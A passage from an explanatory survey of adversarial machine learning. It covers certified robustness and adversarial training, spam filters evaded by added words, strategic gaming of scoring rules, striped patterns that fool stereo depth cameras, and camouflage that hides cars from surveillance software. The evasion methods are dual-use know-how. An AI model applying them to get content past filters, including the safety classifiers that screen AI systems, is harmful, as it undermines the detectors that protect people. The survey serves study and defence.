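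Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed a widely used method, randomised smoothing, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It takes any classifier f and builds a new one, g, by majority vote. To classify x, it adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input number, records the answer of f, and repeats this many times. The answer of g is the most common class. If that class has a true probability p of at least one half under the noise, no perturbation with an L2 length below

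R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer of g. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof uses the worst case for the defender. An attacker who shifts the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and the top class loses votes fastest if f has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. For 90% of the cloud to lie on the correct side of that boundary, the centre must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from it. A shift of 0.64 towards the boundary puts the centre on it and splits the vote evenly. With any other boundary shape, the top class keeps at least as many votes.

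In practice, nobody knows p exactly. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the 99.9% lower confidence limit for p is about 0.87, and the radius shrinks to about 0.55. Even if 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Each certificate therefore takes many runs of the model and holds only with high probability.

The guarantee is also small compared with the noise it requires. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 28, about 43 times the guaranteed 0.64. The guarantee has to cover chosen directions, which can reach the boundary over a much shorter distance than random ones. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy, because f has to recognise more heavily degraded images. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over an image, changes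 each value by a third of a level, far less than the four levels allowed in the RobustBench test.

### Too few training images

One explanation for the remaining gap is that a robust boundary takes more examples to learn. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for a simple case in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). With two normally distributed classes in d dimensions, a single labelled example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but one that withstands L∞ perturbations may need a number of examples that grows roughly with √d, whatever the training method. But when inputs cluster around two values, as MNIST's black and white pixels do, a simple threshold removes the extra requirement.

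Real networks show the pattern that this theory predicts. One of the networks that Amini and colleagues started from correctly classified 99.15% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 93.27% of the test images. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 93.44% on the training images and 73.87% on the test images. Its boundary was far enough from most training images to withstand the attack, but too close to many new ones.

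Extra training images help considerably. In 2020, RobustBench listed two networks of the same design, one trained with additional images and one without. The network trained with additional images had a robust accuracy of 65.87% and a clean accuracy of 91.10%, compared with 57.14% and 85.29% for the other. Networks that set later records relied on artificial images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million of them, 6,000 times the size of the original training set.

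The models that generated these artificial images were trained on CIFAR-10 itself, so at least part of the improvement came from using the same information better. A training method that made full use of the original photographs might not need as many additional images.

### Accuracy against robustness

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some accuracy depends on fragile patterns, so no amount of data would remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness. In their model, one input number is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, while each of the others is only weakly related to the label. Suppose there are 3,072 of these weaker numbers, each averaging 0.054 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of their sum then matches the label 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each number by 0.108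 against the label reverses their averages and reduces that accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first number is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on unaltered data of this kind can have at most 19% accuracy under attack.

Bunzel found that robust models are less accurate in practice than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 points on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is approximate, because for many robust networks Bunzel could find only a related design to compare with.

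However, the leaderboard's history is evidence against a fixed trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. From the network of Mądry and colleagues to the current record, robust accuracy rose from 44% to 75% while clean accuracy rose from 87% to nearly 94%. Extra images improved both, which would be surprising if the two were already in direct conflict. Yang and colleagues also found in 2020 that CIFAR-10 images from different classes differ by several times the usual perturbation budget, so there is a boundary that is both accurate and robust on those images. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a conflict is possible, but photographs may contain enough robust information to avoid most of it.

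### What the optimiser prefers

*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) offers a third explanation, that gradient descent may produce a less robust network than others that also fit the perturbed training images. The paper proves that in a linear model with separable data, gradient descent approaches the solution with the smallest L2 norm among those that withstand the training perturbations. For L∞ perturbations, a solution with a small L1 norm is often better.

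In the worked example, adversarial training with a budget of 0.5 moves the weights towards the direction (3, 1), where the L∞ distance to the boundary is 1.75. A model that puts all its weight on the first number also fits the data and has a larger distance of 2. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, would approach that solution.

In simulations with normally distributed data, the algorithms generalised about equally well without perturbations. Under L∞ perturbations, coordinate descent did better on new examples than gradient descent. The model's design also affected robustness. Writing each weight as a difference of two squares doesn't change which linear classifiers are possible, but it led gradient descent to a different classifier that was more robust on new data.

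No single preference is best for all data. If the correct rule depends on many inputs but each example has only a few nonzero ones, Tsilivis and colleagues expect a small L2 norm to work better, even against L∞ attacks. They also report evidence that, for deep networks, the choice of algorithm matters more as perturbations grow. This account would also help explain overfitting in adversarial training, where accuracy on attacked test images often rises and then falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps improving.

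### Scale and spoiled test images

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far larger networks and more data could go. They trained hundreds of CIFAR-10 networks and fitted the loss with a formula of the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants to be fitted. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain however large they became. The researchers also let the constants depend on the quality of the artificial images.

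The fit indicated that earlier record-holders were too large for their amount of data, and a network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, did beat one with 267 million by about a point. But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect artificial images. Matching the human estimate would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for the paper's best network. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong, but even a thousandth of that computation would be impractical.

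They attribute the plateau to the test itself. An attack on a robust network sometimes changes a small image so much that the original label no longer fits. Based on answers from the three people and GPT-4, they judged 727 of the 2,629 images that fooled their network to be invalid for this reason. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class.

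Invalid images may make a perfect score impossible, but they don't explain why networks are less accurate than people. When the researchers removed those images, the network's accuracy rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, leaving the same 17-point gap as before. Data, training methods and the choice of network must account for that gap. The evidence for data is the most direct, because adding images improved the same network design. But the best current methods use extra data so inefficiently that more data alone seems unlikely to produce human performance.

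### Perturbations the training left out

Adversarial training protects mainly against the perturbations used in training. Amini and colleagues tested a small CIFAR-10 network trained at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 84.59% on clean images, 49.12% under attack at 8/255 and 11.97% at 16/255. Some of the protection carried over to L2 attacks, which were not used in training. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the network scored 59.98%, compared with 67.68% for a network of similar design on RobustBench that was trained for L2 perturbations.

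This is partly because an L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single pixel value by half its range, 16 times as much as the L∞ budget allows, and the network has had no training near the resulting images. Across ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 points between robustness under the usual attack and worst-case robustness over several norms.

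Training on several kinds of perturbation at once reduces the problem but requires more computation, and the aims can conflict. For Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's spheres, the best boundary depends on the norm. Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019 that on some simple data, a classifier has to give up robustness to one kind of perturbation to gain robustness to another. Their result includes trade-offs between norm-limited changes and small rotations or shifts.

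Adversarial training changes more than the distance to the boundary. Paiton and colleagues found that it flattens the boundary, and Gorton and Lewis found signs that it reduces superposition. But a network can become robust within a perturbation budget without learning to sort images as people do (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 2026). Outside that budget, it may still rely on a rule that no person would use.

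## How laboratory attacks compare with deception in practice

Most laboratory attacks keep the perturbation small enough that the altered input looks almost the same as the original. People who deceive classifiers for gain rarely need to do this. A spammer doesn't mind if an email looks odd, as long as it reaches the inbox with its sales pitch intact and the changes don't cost too much.

### Spam filtering as a game

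*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game with penalties for each side. In one version, the spammer gained 20 points for each spam that got through and lost 1 for each added word, so there was no reason to add more than 20 words to a message. The filter lost 1 point for each spam it let through and at least 10 for each legitimate email it blocked.

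The filter used naive Bayes, a method that scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate email. The filter adds up the scores and blocks the email if the total is above a threshold. Because this model is linear, the spammer's best attack is to add the words with the most negative scores until the total drops below the threshold. If a spam is 3 points over the threshold and the best words score −0.8 each, adding four words is enough.

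Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipates the attack. For each email, it estimates how likely the spammer was to have produced that text by disguising another message, and counts this as evidence of spam. They tested both filters on a mailing list with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. In a second version of the attack, the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead of adding words.

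| Filter and attack | Spam let through | Legitimate email blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no attack | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Anticipating filter, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Anticipating filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The attack even helped the new filter avoid blocking legitimate email. A spammer would have disguised any message that looked like spam, so a message that still looked like spam was probably legitimate.

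These results favour the defender, because the filter was given the spammer's costs and method, while the spammer didn't know the filter had changed. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, the game never settled. Words that helped spam get through in one round counted as signs of spam in the next. The spammer then dropped them, which made them useful again.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek tested attacks by spammers who don't know the filter's scores, using a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter trained on Hotmail messages. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

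| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words, no queries | 898 | 845 |
| Words far more common in ordinary English than in spam, no queries | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found by testing, about 3,000 to 4,000 queries | 59 | 20 |
| Best good words found by testing, about 62,000 to 69,000 queries | 29 | 9 |

Adding random dictionary words to an email made it look more like spam, because spammers were already doing this. The figures for attacks without queries come from whichever collection of English text worked best against each filter, and a real spammer would have to guess which one that was. Adding 112 words from a list of news words was enough to beat naive Bayes, but beating logistic regression took 735 words from the same list.

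Logistic regression missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking. But it gave some words very large negative weights, so a spammer who could find those words needed to add fewer of them to get a message past the filter.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. Their attacks with queries cut the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and almost 100%. After retraining on disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. This resembles adversarial training, except that the spammers supply the altered examples. But the retrained filters were apparently tested against the same word lists as before, so the test doesn't show how long they would remain effective against a spammer looking for new words.

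### When applicants respond to the rule

Some people who try to influence a classifier deserve the result they want. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that chooses pupils by the number of books in their homes, because children from homes with many books tend to do well. Parents can then buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. The number of books is then much like a non-robust feature, except that price, rather than a mathematical norm, limits how much it can be changed.

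Their model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant, who knows the rule, may change an input at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and refusal −1, so Contestant will change an input that would be refused if a change costing less than 2 would get it accepted. Jury tries to maximise the share of inputs whose final result matches the correct answer for the original input.

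Suppose a lender accepts applicants with a score of at least 600, and applicants can raise their scores by 30 points without becoming any more likely to repay. Everyone with a true score of 570 or more can now get a loan. The lender can respond by raising the cut-off to 630.

| True score | Inflates it by 30? | Cut-off of 600 | Cut-off of 630 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | Yes | Wrongly accepted | Rightly refused |
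| 580 | No | Rightly refused | Rightly refused |
| 610 | Yes | Rightly accepted | Rightly accepted |
| 610 | No | Rightly accepted | Wrongly refused |

If everyone inflates their score, the new cut-off classifies every applicant correctly. Otherwise, the lender wrongly refuses people with true scores from 600 to 629 who don't inflate them, perhaps because they are honest, don't know the trick or can't afford it. Qualified applicants who inflate their scores get the loan, but they have paid for something of no use to the lender. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) cites separate studies of the social cost of strategic classification and of its unequal effects.

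The higher cut-off reduces mistakes only if enough people inflate their scores. If as many applicants have true scores from 570 to 599 as from 600 to 629, more than half of them must inflate their scores for it to help. Adjusting for gaming can work better on other problems. On spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard support vector machine even when there was little gaming and the spammers' costs were only roughly estimated.

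Their method is efficient when each state has a cost of its own, as with the price of books. For general costs, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no polynomial-time method can always find even a local optimum, unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same, which theorists believe they are not.

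Keeping the cut-off secret is an unreliable alternative, because applicants can work it out from who gets accepted. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points to the risk of an audit instead. If audits make inflating a score too risky, the lender can leave the cut-off at 600 and still accept honest applicants just above it.

### What a deceptive input has to preserve

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attacks by what the attacker has to keep unchanged. In the paper's examples, this constraint has little to do with the norm of the perturbation.

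| Attacker's aim | What must survive | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Stream a pay-per-view boxing match illegally | Viewers can enjoy the match | Cropping, borders, even filming a television screen |
| Get malware past a detector | The program runs and does its damage | Any code that doesn't affect this |
| Pass a face-recognition watch list and human guards | The face looks real and mostly uncovered | Everything else about the face |
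| Unlock a stolen phone by face recognition | Nothing | Everything |

Some of these rules allow far larger changes than a norm budget does, but they also forbid many small ones. For instance, the PDF attack by Biggio and colleagues could only add keywords. The measurements used by network intrusion detectors depend on one another, so changing one alone may produce a combination that no real traffic could have. A phishing page has to fool a person as well as a detector. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues studied how users perceive pages altered to evade detection.

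A printed pattern has to fool the classifier despite distortions from the printer and camera, changing light, and a range of distances and angles. An attacker can optimise the pattern over many simulated views, but a pattern that works in all of them usually has to be conspicuous.

### Stripes that change a measured distance

Some physical patterns are simple enough to occur by accident. Sara Rampazzi's team and researchers at two Japanese universities studied how stripes and checkerboards affect stereo cameras, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Vehicles, drones and robots use these pairs of cameras to judge distance.

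A stereo system finds the same point in both images and measures its disparity, the number of pixels by which it shifts from one image to the other. The distance is then

focal length × gap between the cameras / disparity

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a disparity of 40 pixels means the point is 7.5 metres away. The system finds the disparity by looking for the shift at which the two images match best. But if a surface has stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, shifts of 32, 40 and 48 pixels all match about equally well. These correspond to distances of 9.4, 7.5 and 6.25 metres, so a slight disturbance can change the answer by more than a metre.

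In one test, the Florida researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. A small, well-placed pattern could cause the error, and so could a striped fence, without any attacker.

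The team also changed the conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested their approach in simulations and with a real vehicle at a controlled site. The university's announcement gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often such a pattern would make a vehicle brake on an ordinary road.

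Depth estimation outputs a distance for each pixel instead of a class, so it is not classification. Two equally good matches resemble a tie between two classes, since a small change decides which one is chosen. But conventional algorithms make the same mistake without training on labelled images, so this case is not evidence about how training places decision boundaries.

The details of a repeated pattern affect how far it shifts a network's depth estimate. In *DepthVanish* (2025), Xing, Cao and colleagues inserted patches of repeated texture into street scenes and measured their effect on a neural network for stereo depth. At a true distance of 7 metres, the network estimated 7.1 metres for a plain repeated patch. Horizontal gaps between the repeats raised the estimate to 7.2 metres, vertical gaps to 12.7, and both together to 14.1. The effect was weaker when the patch was close to the camera,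 and it varied with the viewing angle. Xing and colleagues then optimised the texture and gaps together, and the resulting patch also fooled a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) builds its patch from simple elements, such as repeated blocks and hollow areas, instead of optimising it pixel by pixel.

### What attackers are known to do

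Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes too small for a person to notice, and found no compelling example. Researchers often justify their defences with the example of a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. An attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A driver can smear mud on a number plate to stop traffic cameras from reading it. Attackers can also submit ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, and a defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs makes this easier.

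Gilmer and colleagues also tested the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with changes that could exceed the norm budget but left the digit readable. When they changed only the background pixels, by any amount, the network's accuracy fell to zero. When they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, without using the network's weights, it took a median of six tries to cause an error.

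Whether a robust model is worth its lower clean accuracy also depends on how common attacks are. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a robust model was preferable to an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks. The record CIFAR-10 network is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary network on clean images but 75.3 points more accurate under attack, so it makes fewer mistakes overall if attacks exceed 5.9/(5.9 + 75.3), or 7.3%, of inputs. This calculation counts every mistake equally, although a single missed attack may do far more harm than an ordinary error.

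In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found no case in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They also obtained a security company's data on some 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training set, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

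In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Attackers may also face more than one classifier. Facebook's spam system has several layers, and the first ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Attackers see the result only after a delay, which makes it harder to learn from each attempt. Developers also use classifiers to screen the inputs and outputs of AI systems, and some users have reason to want those classifiers to make mistakes.

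More recent work on security software supports this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can neither compute the gradients of a deployed intrusion detector nor easily query it, so simple blind changes are more practical. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. This resembles a gradient attack, except that the attacker has no gradient to guide the search.

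This evidence suggests that gradient attacks are rare, but it can't rule them out, and Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove their claim. The phishing study examined only pages near the decision boundary, so it would not have included pages from an attacker who followed Biggio and colleagues' advice to push well past the boundary. Victims may also fail to notice or report a successful attack.

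At the Def Con security conference in August 2026, Bill Swearingen presented a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in an optimised, computer-generated pattern. Money.it's *Le auto invisibili sono possibili?* reports that cameras recorded the car as usual but the connected software failed to detect it. Tsui (2026), in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, says more cautiously that such patterns can hinder some surveillance algorithms. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025) describes a sticker for number plates and warns that using it in Florida could still lead to jail. Swearingen's demonstration is evidence that such patterns can work outside a laboratory, but not that criminals use them, since his aim was to give people a way to opt out of tracking.

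### Why researchers still study small perturbations

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique with Gilmer, disagreed with part of it. Gilmer and the other authors argued that a classifier that gets a larger share of the available inputs wrong should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. The fast gradient sign method produces one altered image for each original, a tiny share of all possible images, yet it fools most undefended networks.

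Small perturbations also help reveal what a model has learned, whether or not attackers would use them. If a picture still plainly shows a dog but the classifier's answer has changed, the classifier must be using something other than what a person sees. Ilyas and colleagues were able to show that networks learn fragile patterns by using perturbations that left the visible content almost unchanged. Knocking over a stop sign also causes an error, but that error doesn't reveal which patterns the classifier uses.

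Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended norm budgets as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. They hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems, but Gilmer and colleagues concluded in 2018 that this had not happened.
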